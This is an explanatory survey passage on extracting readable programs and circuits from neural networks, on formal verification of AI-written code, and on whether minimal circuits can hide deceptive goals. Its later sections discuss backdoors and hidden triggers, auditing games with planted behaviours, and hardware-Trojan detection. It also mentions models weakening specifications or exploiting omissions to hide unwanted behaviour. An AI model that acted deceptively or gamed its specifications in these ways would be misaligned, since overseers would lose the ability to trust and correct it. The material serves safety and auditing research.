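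In the simplest example, a program is trained to read a string such as a1b2b2a and output the number that followed the last letter earlier in the string, which is 1 here. The trained program has two heads. At each position, the first head stores the previous token, so the position holding 1 stores "a". The second head starts from the final "a", finds a position that stores "a" and copies the token there. The program made no mistakes on new strings, and a person can follow it in a minute or two.

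Harder tasks produced messier programs. On seven standard exercises with sequences of at most 8 or 16 symbols, such as sorting and checking brackets, five programs got more than 99% of symbols right. A sorting program ran to about 300 lines, plus a table of weights for the final choice, and relied on many rules of thumb. For instance, one head looks for a 1 when filling the early places and for a 4 when filling the later ones. With longer sequences and more symbols, ordinary transformers did better, by over 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues could write perfect programs by hand for many of these tasks, so they mainly blame the training method for failing to find good ones.

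*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) improved the training and made the attention heads more flexible. The table compares its results with its own rerun of the 2023 method.

| Task | 2023 method: accuracy | Lines | 2025 method: accuracy | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the number after a repeated letter | 100% | 107 | 100% | 101 |
| Sort symbols | 99.98% | 945 | 99.86% | 895 |
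| Match two kinds of bracket | 97.98% | 1,316 | 98.14% | 1,065 |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 76.44% | 1,334 | 80.80% | 894 |
| Count symbols that are equally frequent | 66.78% | 586 | 91.81% | 513 |

The programs became shorter, but sorting eight symbols still takes almost 900 lines, while a Python programmer can do it in one. The line count may also make the newer method look better than it is, because its heads can blend a true/false rule with a real-valued score, and a reader has to take both into account.

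### A perfect test score and a wrong answer

In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) found that the usual scores overstated how well these programs performed. Earlier work scored each output symbol separately, so a sum with one wrong digit still earned most of the credit. On adding numbers of up to two digits, the best program in their first round got 75.12% of symbols right but only 2.73% of complete answers. For ranking by frequency, the figures were 82.89% and 16.45%.

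One program was trained to replace each symbol in a list with the number of times that symbol occurs, so that 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. It had a perfect score even when graded on complete answers, but an SMT solver then found that it got a list of seven 4s wrong, answering 6 in every position. Reading the code showed that the program had counted to seven correctly, but its list of possible answers stopped at six because no training example had needed a seven.

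Lee and colleagues ran a second model with the same settings on all 335,922 possible lists of up to seven symbols. It failed on 42, or about one in 8,000, which is rare enough for a random test to miss. They added examples with larger counts and trained five new models, all of which got every list right. Finding and fixing the problem required both the solver and a reader, because the solver found the failure without explaining it, and someone reading the counting code would have seen nothing wrong.

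The frequency-ranking program was much harder to understand. It has over 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should answer 4, 3, 1, but it answers 4, 4, 1. The researchers traced the second place and found that the program had correctly counted four 4s. The trouble came when the final step turned that count into scores:

| Contribution to the score | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
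|---|---|---|
| Everything except the count of 4s | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

The right answer scored slightly higher until the program factored in the count. With different training data and a larger model, the program answered 4, 1, 1 instead, again because a correct count shifted the scores toward the wrong answer. The researchers could explain individual errors like these, but they did not recover the whole ranking method from the program's 2,000 lines, even though each line is exact.

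The discretization gap appears here too. At one point in training, an addition model got 90.50% of answers right while its choices were still mixtures, but the program extracted from it at that point got 14.16%. Verification time also grew quickly with input length. On the task of counting equally frequent symbols, the solver needed about 100 minutes for inputs of length seven and did not finish length eight within eight hours, so the researchers ran the program on every input of length eight instead.

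### Recovering short formulas

Some methods try to recover the algorithm a network uses, which can give much shorter programs than translating the network part by part. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao et al., 2024) does this for small recurrent networks with a method called MIPS. MIPS first looks for the smallest network that solves a task perfectly, then records the network's memory on many inputs. The recorded values are real numbers, but they often form tight clusters. A network that adds two binary numbers has four clusters, one for each combination of the output digit and the carry bit. MIPS labels each cluster, which turns the network into a lookup table, and then searches for the shortest formula that reproduces the table.

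MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo could not solve from examples. All the tasks were small operations on lists of whole numbers, and the researchers had already dropped any that their networks could not learn perfectly.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, brought formula search to a restricted transformer. Each attention head in their Discrete Transformer can only copy one number from one position, and each small block of neurons usually combines just two numbers. Another program then looks for a formula that fits each block. For one task, which is to report whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, the raw code was full of constants such as 0.41 and 3.57. Algebra reduced it to

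$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2\,x_t\,x_{t-1}.$$

This is the relaxed formula for XOR used to train gate networks. Here, gradient descent found it without being given any gates to choose from. The extracted code reached an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of 24 tasks on whole numbers. It scored 0.67 on division by three and 0.02 on a task about magnetism. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, and they acknowledge that their design cannot do everything a transformer can. Because each part combines so few values, calculations over longer sequences may need more layers.

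A designer who already knows a good algorithm can build much of it into the network. Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, did this for formulas made of AND, OR and NOT. On each pass, their model counts parentheses to find the most deeply nested parts, evaluates them and replaces them with their results. It turns ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)) into (1 AND 1) and then into 1. They proved that a hand-built version with 280 parameters is correct for formulas of any depth, as long as every operation has its own parentheses. Models that started from random parameters and were trained only on formulas one or two levels deep learned readable parameters and then evaluated deeper formulas perfectly. The proof covers every depth, whereas a solver that works through one length at a time covers only the lengths it has checked. But the designers had to know the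 algorithm first, so an auditor had little left to discover.

### Decompiling ordinary transformers

Most transformers have no such restrictions. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated small GPT-2-style models into a variant of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The first version of each program is exact except for a small approximation in how the model rescales its values. It gives a separate variable to every route that information can take through the layers, so its length grows exponentially with depth. The program for finding the most frequent character in a string had 56 lines for a one-layer model and 16,201,616 for a four-layer model.

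Pruning then removed the parts that had little effect on the answers, which reduced both programs to the same three lines. These lines calculate each character's share of the string and output the character with the largest share.

Another program decides which brackets may come next when brackets can be nested at most four deep. The sparse language model's bracket counter failed on long lists because it used an average, which shrinks as the text grows. This program uses averages too, but it compares them with the share of a marker that appears exactly once, at the start of the text. With $n$ tokens so far, it allows another opening bracket if

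$$\frac{\text{opening} - \text{closing}}{n} < 4 \times \frac{1}{n}.$$

Both sides shrink at the same rate, so the length cancels out. Someone who had read the two programs could predict which model would fail on long inputs.

The researchers counted a program as a success if it matched the model on at least 90% of inputs. Where models trained on short inputs also worked on longer ones, the method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and on 9 of 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules). It failed on every model that could not handle longer inputs. An auditor who finds no short program that fits may therefore have reason to suspect that the model relies on tricks that won't work on longer inputs. But a 90% match on random inputs is a weak guarantee against a hidden trigger, because pruning could have removed the trigger from the program. Huang and colleagues think a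 whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though parts of one might.

### A language classifier in truth tables

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate*, attempted a complete conversion of a pretrained language model. They started with DistilGPT2, a small six-block model that they had trained further to sort tweets into four emotions. In the converted circuit, each token carries a discrete state in place of a list of real numbers. The circuit gives every pair of tokens a whole-number score from a small table, and each token attends to those with scores close to the best. Rules of the form "if these facts hold, move to this state" then update the tokens. At the end, every true fact $\ell$ about the last token and the tokens it attends to casts a whole-number vote $W_{\ell c}$ for or against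 each emotion $c$:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \Big( b_c + \sum_{\ell \text{ true}} W_{\ell c} \Big),$$

where $b_c$ is a fixed starting score. The conversion works from the last block down to the first, so each block only has to preserve the distinctions that later blocks use. It also learns only from examples that DistilGPT2 gets right, to avoid copying its mistakes.

A second version of the circuit replaces the comparison of attention scores with learned rules, so every step before the final vote is a rule. The natural baseline is a bag of words, which adds up a weight for each piece of a word and ignores their order.

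| Classifier | Correct on new tweets | Same answer as DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 74.7% | 100% |
| Circuit that compares scores | 67.7% | 71.0% |
| Bag of words | 64.0% | 65.3% |
| Circuit that uses only rules | 56.4% | 58.2% |

DistilGPT2 beats the bag of words by 10.7 points, and the better circuit keeps 3.7 of those points, about a third. The circuit does worse on agreement with DistilGPT2. The bag of words gives the same answer as DistilGPT2 on 65.3% of tweets, and the circuit closes only about a sixth of the gap to full agreement. It therefore misses most of what the network does beyond weighing individual words, and the version that uses only rules does worse than the bag of words, which ignores word order.

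Converting more blocks changes more of the model's answers. On average over five text tasks, converting only the last block of a six-block BERT model left 91.6% of its answers unchanged. That share fell to 83.7% with three blocks converted and 76.1% with all six.

The circuit does make its decisions readable. For the tweet "So exhausted I could cry", followed by a crying emoji, 61 facts hold at the end. The three that most strongly favor sadness over joy concern the words "exhausted" and "cry". The circuit gives "exhausted" the same code as "feel" and "alone", and "cry" the same code as "bad" and "lack". An auditor can check all of this, but the audit helps only if the operator deploys the circuit and accepts its lower accuracy.

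### Programs that make decisions

Programs can also control a machine or play a game. In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy, a rule for choosing what to do in each situation, by trying actions and receiving rewards. Gradient descent cannot easily change a program's structure, so researchers often train a network first and then search for a program that imitates it. Verma and colleagues did this for a simulated racing car in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their programs were short formulas with a few conditions, similar to controllers that engineers write. The programs drove slower laps than the network, but they drove more smoothly and performed better on new tracks.

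Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama went on to verify such policies in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). Their method, VIPER, trains a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions that ends in an action. It lets the tree play, asks the network what it would have done in the situations the tree got into, and trains the tree again on those answers. A situation $s$ counts for more when a bad action there would be costly:

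$$\text{weight}(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the reward the network expects from its own choice and $Q(s,a)$ is the reward it expects after action $a$. The researchers proved that one tree never loses a toy version of Pong and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. Both trees performed as well as the networks they imitated. But their inputs were a few meaningful numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, which a policy that works from camera images is not given.

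Searching for a program quickly becomes impractical as the program gets longer. With 20 options at each step, there are about 10 trillion ten-step programs. DreamCoder, a system that Ellis and colleagues described in 2021, shortens the search by finding code that its solutions to earlier tasks share and turning it into a library of new functions. If a ten-step program becomes three calls to a library of 30 functions, there are only 27,000 candidates. DreamCoder also trains a network to guess which functions a new task will need. The finished programs run without that network, so an auditor can ignore it. But the auditor has to understand the library, including unnamed functions that the system built from its own earlier ones.

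### Language models that write code and proofs

Today the easiest way to get a program is to ask a language model for one. The model can also write a proof in a language such as Lean, where programs, specifications and proofs can share a file. A small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step of the proof. For *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 specifications and asked language models for code that provably met them. The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the programming language Rust) and 82% in Dafny, a language that leaves much of the proof to a solver.

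Scores have risen quickly since then, partly because models now work in a loop with the proof checker. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of 423 Lean tasks when answering without reasoning, and 60.3% with reasoning, a record of its earlier attempts and a search tool for known theorems. *P$^{3}$* (2026) has the model plan the program and the proof together, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on VERINA, a set of 189 programming tasks, from 59.3% to 72.0%.

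*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results. Its system runs many copies of Claude Fable 5 on different parts of a proof. It proved or disproved the statements in all 189 VERINA tasks and in 597 of 600 proof tasks from existing verification projects. The statements were fixed in advance and the system wrote only the proofs, so these scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

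The researchers then built a harder test from Rust programs that a language model had written for programming puzzles. Proofs about real code must cover details that textbook versions leave out, such as showing that no sum grows too large for the computer's fixed-size numbers when proving that a function always returns an answer. The system proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements (52.7%), with 30 minutes for each. A perfect score may have been impossible, because the researchers had asked for some false statements.

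The main attraction for an audit is that nobody has to trust the model that wrote the code, because the proof would hold even if the model were deceptive or careless. According to Ganguly and colleagues, the guarantee depends on the statement being proved, the axioms that the proof may use, and Lean's kernel. They lock the statement before the proof begins, because a model might otherwise weaken it, add a convenient axiom or leave a gap. The proofs concern a Lean translation of each Rust program, so the researchers also had to connect them to the program that will run. They did this by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the results.

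Most of the risk then lies in the specification. If it only requires a sorting program to return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. *P$^{3}$* notes a similar real case, in which models sometimes satisfy a specification with code that would take impractically long to run, because the specification doesn't require it to be fast. A hostile model could use any such omission to hide unwanted behavior.

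High benchmark scores are weak evidence that models can write good specifications. According to *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), most benchmarks supply the specification, and only VERINA and CLEVER test the whole path in Lean from an English description to proven code. The proof also covers only the program. The language model remains as opaque as before, and the audit doesn't cover anything else it does, such as giving advice or operating a computer.

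### Deploying only what can be proved

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro turned these ideas into a plan for AI safety in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They want developers to use powerful networks to discover knowledge and algorithms, have AI tools extract the results as conventional code, and deploy the code only with a proof that it meets human requirements. Chips would run only code that has such a proof. The plan relies on the fact that a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check, so people could use an AI system they do not trust to find it. Tegmark later co-authored MIPS, which tests the extraction step, and the vericoding benchmark, which tests the proof step.

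*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Tegmark and Omohundro, sets out a broader framework. A guarantee needs a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification, given the world model. The proof can be about probabilities, such as an upper limit on the chance of a harmful outcome.

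Critics doubt that many important tasks have a compact program to extract. Nobody has written a short program that recognizes cats in photographs, and a program containing as many facts as a language model would have to store them all. The extraction results so far support the critics. The methods work on toy tasks that already have short solutions, but the one complete conversion of a pretrained language model lost most of the original's advantage over a bag-of-words model.

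If a computer checks the proof, no person has to read the program, so it doesn't have to be short enough to read. But a long program still has to be provable, and the solver that ran out of time on inputs of length eight was working on a very small one. If nobody can read the program, the auditor also has to rely on verification alone.

The specification may be impossible to write, for the same reason that nobody can yet verify honesty. Andrew Dickson also objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof concerns a mathematical model of the world, and that nobody has an accurate enough model of the dangers that worry people most, such as engineered diseases. Supporters answer that a conservative model can allow for its own uncertainty, and that an operator can compare its predictions with events and switch the system to a safe mode when they diverge. This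 approach works better for a power grid, whose physics engineers know well, than for a chatbot that influences what people believe.

A more modest version of the plan keeps the network but adds a small verified program that checks each action the network proposes. The program allows an action only if it can show that the action stays within set limits. The network can then be as large and unreadable as its task requires, because only the program has to be verified. This suits machines with measurable limits, such as a maximum dose or a minimum distance between aircraft. For a language model, the checking program would have to judge whether a paragraph is harmful, and the only programs that can do this well are other language models.

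## Whether the smallest circuit is the safest one

Many of the circuits and programs described so far became readable only after someone made them smaller. A smaller model also has less room for unintended behavior. A developer might therefore train for the smallest model that can do the task, hoping it will be safe as well as easy to read.

### Putting a price on size

The most direct size penalty counts the nonzero weights in a network and adds the count to the loss:

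$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_j \mathbf{1}[w_j \neq 0].$$

L0 regularization adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each nonzero weight, so a weight is worth keeping only if it lowers the loss by more than $\lambda$. Gradient descent can't work on the count of nonzero weights directly, because a small change to a weight leaves the count the same unless the weight lands exactly on zero. The usual solution, which resembles the relaxation of logic gates, gives each weight a switch that is on with probability $\pi_j$. The sum of these probabilities replaces the count, so training can lower each probability gradually. Every switch must be fixed on or off at the end, which can create a discretization gap.

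A simpler substitute, the L1 penalty, adds up the absolute values of the weights. *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (Elser and Lal, 2026) compares it with a hard limit on the number of weights per neuron. Each network had to learn one step of a cellular automaton with 16 cells in a ring, where each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbors. The network with the penalty first learned all the training examples, then shed its unneeded connections. With 160 examples, it also got every test bit right. The network with the hard limit, which cut each neuron back to three weights after every update, never got more than about 66% of the training bits right. These were single runs with different learning rates, but they suggest that a network needs spare connections until it has found a solution. OpenAI's sparse language models also have a hard limit, but they start dense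 and the limit is tightened gradually.

Description length puts the model and its errors on the same scale. Imagine sending somebody the correct answers to 1,000 yes/no questions. The sender can transmit a circuit that answers most of them, plus a list of the questions it gets wrong. The best circuit $M$ for the data $D$ is the one with the shortest total message:

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M).$$

As a made-up example, suppose a gate takes 20 bits to describe: 4 for its operation and 8 for each of its two inputs, which can come from any of 256 signals. Describing an error takes 10 bits, enough to pick out one question in 1,000.

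| Gates | Errors | Bits for the gates | Bits for the errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always answers "no") | 200 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 40 | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| 25 | 5 | 500 | 50 | 550 |
| 60 | 0 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |

The 25-gate circuit has the shorter total description, even though the 60-gate circuit makes no mistakes. The extra 35 gates take 700 bits to describe and save only 50 bits elsewhere, so they probably just memorize five odd cases.

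The penalty can help an auditor by removing hidden triggers, but it can also remove rules for rare cases, even important ones. A hidden trigger made of eight gates adds 160 bits, so if it never comes up in the 1,000 questions, deleting it shortens the message. A safety rule that takes one gate and matters for one question adds 20 bits and saves 10, so deleting it also shortens the message.

A third option is to fix the number of gates in advance and check whether any circuit of that size performs the task. A SAT solver can determine this exactly for very small circuits.

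### One gate from the minimum

Elser and Lal's main method makes networks sparse without counting anything. Every signal is −1 or +1, and each node is a Boolean threshold function, which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sign of the sum. They also require the sum to stay well away from zero:

$$y = \mathrm{sgn}(w \cdot x), \qquad |w \cdot x| \geq \sqrt{m/\sigma}, \qquad w \cdot w = m.$$

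Here $m$ is the number of inputs and $\sigma$ is a number that the designer picks. This margin condition limits each node to $\sigma$ inputs that matter, for the following reason:

1. If an input matters, then for some setting of the other inputs, flipping it changes the sign of the sum.
2. The flip changes the sum by twice the input's weight. On one side of the flip, the sum must therefore be no further from zero than that weight.
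3. If $n$ inputs matter, the smallest of their weights is at most $\sqrt{m/n}$, because the squares of all the weights add up to $m$.
4. The margin condition can therefore hold only if $\sqrt{m/\sigma} \leq \sqrt{m/n}$, which means $n \leq \sigma$.

With $\sigma = 3$, a node can only copy an input or take a majority vote of three inputs, with or without negations. If one of the three is a constant, the vote becomes an AND or an OR of the other two. The proof assumes that each node receives every combination of its relevant inputs during training, which is realistic when there are only three.

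Training uses no loss. Each training example gets its own copy of the network, and the finished network has to satisfy two sets of conditions. In set $A$, every node in every copy obeys its threshold and margin. In set $B$, the two ends of each wire agree and all the copies share the same weights. Each set is easy to satisfy alone. With all the weights and signals collected in $z$, the program repeatedly makes the update

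$$z \leftarrow z + \beta\,\big(P_B(2P_A(z) - z) - P_A(z)\big),$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ find the nearest point in each set and $\beta$ is the step size. When the two points coincide, the conditions all hold and training is finished. The signals are then exactly −1 or +1, so no discretization gap remains.

In one test, a network had to learn a circuit that multiplies two numbers from 0 to 3, using all 16 possible multiplications as examples. Elser and Lal shrank the network by trial and error to three layers of four nodes. Three of the 12 trained nodes only copied a value. The other nine were eight AND gates and one OR gate, some with negated inputs.

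A SAT solver then found the true minimum by searching for a circuit with no gates, then one, and so on, using ANDs and ORs with optional negations. The minimum was eight gates. This number depends on which gates are allowed, and if XOR counted as a single gate, seven would be enough.

The restriction to simple gates also let networks learn from few examples. Elser and Lal generated data from random circuits with five layers of 32 nodes. Each node could be any of 43,714 gates, so specifying one node takes 15.4 bits and specifying all 160 takes about 2,467. About 599 of those bits are redundant, because reordering the nodes in a layer or making certain negations doesn't change the function. That leaves 1,868 bits. Each example supplied 10.6 or 14.2 bits, depending on the type of circuit, so 176 or 132 examples should be enough. Test accuracy approached 100% with 256 examples but not with 128.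 An ordinary network trained on 256 examples from one of the circuits got only about 74% of the test bits right.

These tasks suited the method unusually well because the data came from circuits of exactly the kind it allows. There is no such guarantee for photographs or text. When no exact solution exists, the method finds an approximate one, and the proof of sparsity no longer applies because some margins are not met. The method also keeps a copy of the network for every example, which is impractical with large datasets. Elser and Lal can process the examples in batches, but learning suffered when the batches became small. Their software runs on a single processor core, and their digit classifier has one layer and reads images of 8 × 8 pixels. They leave language for future work.

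### Why the true minimum is out of reach

The exact search worked because the multiplier is tiny. Even so, there are about $8 \times 10^{17}$ ways to choose eight such gates and their inputs, and the solver succeeded only by ruling out huge numbers of them at once.

No fast method is known for finding the smallest equivalent of a larger circuit, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists, because it would also solve the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any input makes a circuit output 1. If no input does, the smallest equivalent circuit is a constant 0, so minimizing the circuit would answer the question. Chip designers use programs that look for a small enough circuit instead of the smallest one.

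For an image with 784 true/false pixels, nobody can write down the correct output for all $2^{784}$ inputs. A designer can only ask for the smallest circuit that fits the training examples, and that circuit may do anything on other inputs.

### Fewer gates, more jobs per gate

The solver's eight-gate multiplier shows why a minimal circuit can be hard to read. It multiplies the two-bit numbers $a_1 a_0$ and $b_1 b_0$.

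| Gate | Formula | Digit of the product |
|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ | $a_0$ AND $b_0$ | 1s |
| $g_2$ | $a_1$ AND $b_1$ | |
| $g_3$ | $a_1$ AND $b_0$ | |
| $g_4$ | $a_0$ AND $b_1$ | |
| $g_5$ | $g_3$ OR $g_4$ | |
| $g_6$ | $g_1$ AND $g_2$ | 8s |
| $g_7$ | $g_2$ AND NOT $g_1$ | 4s |
| $g_8$ | $g_5$ AND NOT $g_6$ | 2s |

In multiplication by hand, the 2s digit is 1 when exactly one of $g_3$ and $g_4$ is 1, so a reader would expect a gate that detects when both are 1. The circuit instead uses $g_6$, the 8s digit. This works because $g_3$ and $g_4$ are both 1 only when all four input bits are 1, which means 3 × 3, and 9 is the only product in the table whose 8s digit is 1. A reader who had labeled $g_6$ "the 8s digit" would have to discover this coincidence to understand why the 2s digit depends on it. Gate $g_1$ gives the 1s digit, helps to produce the 8s digit and can also switch off the 4s digit.

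Twelve gates are enough to build each digit separately. That circuit is 50% larger, but a person can read it one digit at a time, and changing one digit doesn't affect the others. A strict penalty on the number of gates instead favors parts with several meanings, like the polysemantic neurons of a dense network.

Penalties on connections produce networks that are easier to understand, because a network can still have more neurons, each with a more specialized role, as in the wider models that Gao and colleagues trained.

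### Can the smallest circuit have goals of its own?

In his 2018 post *Open question*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a task could contain a "daemon", his word for a subsystem with its own goals. If it could not, small size would guarantee more than readability. He imagined searching for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past. The search might find one containing a daemon that predicts well only because doing so serves its goals, and that might stop predicting well when conditions change.

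He suspected that it could not, because the subsystem wastes gates computing whether predicting well is still in its interest. If the answer is always yes during the task, replacing those gates with a constant "yes" would give a smaller circuit that does the task equally well, so the original was not the smallest.

The argument is right that the smallest circuit contains no gate that gives the same output on every input in the task, since a constant could replace it. But a subsystem with goals may not have a single gate that represents its decision to cooperate. The decision could be spread over many gates that also help with the prediction. Christiano noted that the subsystem might even be cryptographically scrambled, in which case no fast procedure could turn the circuit into a smaller one. One reply was that the argument depends only on a smaller circuit existing, but an auditor would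 also need a way to find it.

Another reply questioned whether an unwanted goal takes extra gates. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people mostly pursue things like tasty food and friendship, partly because working out how to leave the most descendants would take far too much computation. The smallest circuit that did as well as a person at leaving descendants might pursue the same things because doing so takes fewer gates, and it would keep pursuing them in a world where they no longer helped. Christiano accepted the point and narrowed his claim to subsystems that do the task as a means to some other end.

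Some tasks also require the circuit to contain an agent. A circuit that predicts an opponent's moves in a game may have to model the opponent, including their wish to win. A circuit that can run any program for a fixed number of steps will simulate a person if somebody gives it a program that does so. Christiano replied that the claim would have to exclude such tasks, but nobody could say precisely which ones.

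The most developed counterargument is *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) by Evan Hubinger, who later led the experiment on the language model with the hidden 2024 trigger. It has three steps:

1. Suppose that for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit has to learn. Given training data for a task, it searches for a model that fits the data and then runs that model.
2. Suppose that on at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive model, which fits the data but later behaves badly.
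3. Combine all the tasks into one big task. The smallest circuit for the big task does the same search, so it sometimes runs the deceptive model.

The size penalty makes the circuit itself as small as possible, but it doesn't apply to the models the circuit finds, so those models need not be small.

The third step holds, but as one commenter observed, it would hold equally well with any other property in place of "deceptive". The case therefore rests on the two suppositions. Another commenter disputed the first by reversing Christiano's reasoning, arguing that if a search always ends with the same answer, a smaller circuit could skip the search and contain the answer. Hubinger replied that storing answers takes more gates as tasks multiply. As a made-up example, if each stored answer needs 1,000 gates and a general learner needs a billion, the learner is smaller once there are more than a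 million tasks. The commenter agreed that a giant table would eventually be larger than the learner, but expected clever rules of thumb to be smaller than both. They did not settle the matter. The argument does not try to prove the second supposition, that learning sometimes produces deceptive models.

Christiano later called Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing "no" to the question of whether the smallest circuit is always safe. He still saw some promise in penalizing computation, if the circuit could be made to apply the same penalty to its own searches.

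The debate is about circuits with few gates, which are not the same as programs with short descriptions. A program of a few lines can run for years, whereas a circuit without memory needs separate gates for every step. Hubinger considers a preference for short descriptions more dangerous than a preference for small circuits, because some very short programs might be powerful planners with simple goals, and few simple goals match what people want. Christiano thought that almost all realistic training favors short descriptions, for example by using the same weights in many places. A guarantee about the smallest circuit would therefore not apply directly to the models that developers train.

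### What a size penalty could still rule out

The smallest possible circuit that reproduces the training outputs would exclude any separate group of gates that only detects a condition absent from the training data. Such a group always outputs 0 on that data, so removing it would shrink the circuit without changing those outputs. This would rule out hidden triggers that arise by accident and serve no purpose in training.

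In practice, however, penalizing circuit size during training doesn't produce the smallest possible circuit, and a trigger needs very few gates. In one chip design discussed below, the planted logic takes up 171 of 9.87 million gates, or about 0.002%. If training left a 61-million-gate image network 1% larger than necessary, it would have about 600,000 extra gates.

An attacker who can add examples to the training data also gets around the size penalty, because the trigger then becomes part of the task. In the description-length example, an eight-gate trigger saves at least as much description length as it adds once it gets 17 of the attacker's examples right. The penalty also doesn't prevent an unwanted rule that needs no extra gates, such as the one that rated asthma patients as low-risk.

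An absolute limit on circuit size gives a cruder but firmer guarantee. A circuit with 900 gates is too small to contain an elaborate plan to deceive anyone, whatever its training data contained, but it is also too small to contain a language model.

### Testing auditors on planted behavior

The practical test would be to plant the same unwanted behavior in dense, sparse and discrete models of similar ability and compare how often auditors find it in each. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The evidence in favor of sparse models is about readability. Their circuits are smaller, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could explain a larger share of their weights. Neither result shows that an auditor would find a hidden behavior.

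Researchers do run such tests on ordinary language models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the usual format, an auditing game, in which an automated auditor tries to uncover a planted behavior with and without a particular tool. *AuditBench* (2026) may be the largest set of test models. It has 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or being secretly loyal to a country, that the model doesn't admit to when asked. Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped, but the auditor did best with tools that only send prompts and read the answers. This is a reason to doubt that readable internals would decide an audit, although these models were not designed to be readable.

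The results also depend on how the developers planted the behavior. Models that had learned it from made-up documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations. Sometimes the planted behavior barely appears. Of the 13 AuditBench models that *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened, only seven showed their behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than an unmodified model. A comparison of dense and sparse models would need the same check, because an auditor could miss a behavior just because the model rarely shows it. *Would this change your answer?* cautions that success with planted behavior may not carry over to behavior that arises naturally.

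No kind of auditing is guaranteed to find everything. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) cites a proof that, if a mathematical conjecture holds, some planted behavior is infeasible to detect even with full access to a network's weights.

### How well inspectors find planted gates in chips

The nearest evidence on discrete models comes from chip security. Chip designs often include parts from outside suppliers, and a dishonest supplier could add a hardware Trojan, a few gates that do harm under a rare condition. An inspector has the complete list of gates and wires, as an auditor of a logic gate network would.

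Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, trained programs to spot planted gates from 36 measurements, such as how many inputs a gate has and how rarely its output changes. Their 16 circuits, based on five designs, contained 340 planted gates among 49,124. The table shows one detector's results, averaged over the five designs.

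| Training data | Planted gates found | Innocent gates flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Other gates from the same circuits | 94% | 0.11% |
| Other circuits, mostly including the same design | 73% | 0.24% |
| Other designs only | 55% | 0.74% |

Most of the detector's apparent skill came from having already seen the normal gates, because different versions of a design share nearly all of them. The last row is closest to the position of someone auditing a newly trained network, but results varied widely around its average. All three types of detector tested found at least 92% of the planted gates in one unfamiliar design and at most 20% in another. These figures are a rough guide at best, because they come from only five designs.

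*ADVERSARIAL* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026) describes a program that searches for planted gates without labeled examples or a clean copy of the design. The program converts a circuit into two-input AND gates with optional negations, learns which connections are typical of that circuit, and ranks the gates by how unusual their connections are. Checking the top 10% of the list would find 60% of the planted gates on average, ranging from 10% on one circuit to 100% on another. For the design with 9.87 million gates, that means checking almost a million gates to find 154 of the 171 planted ones.

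The program did better on the large designs than on most of the small ones, finding 90% of the planted gates in each of the six largest. Popryho and colleagues attribute this to large chips containing many copies of the same arithmetic, which makes an added gate stand out. A trained convolutional network also has repeated parts, but a randomly wired gate network has no regular pattern for a planted gate to break. Its hidden behavior might not form a separate group of gates either, because training can build it out of gates that also do useful work. Auditors of trained networks could therefore easily do worse than these chip inspectors, whose task was also easier because nobody had redesigned the Trojans to escape their detectors.

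Chip inspectors can't always prove that a design is clean. According to Popryho and colleagues, formal verification can replace a trusted reference copy only when the specification covers everything the circuit is allowed to do, which is possible only for restricted types of design. Engineers can write such a specification for a multiplier, but for a network that learned its task from labeled photographs, the only full description of the intended behavior may be the labelers' judgment.
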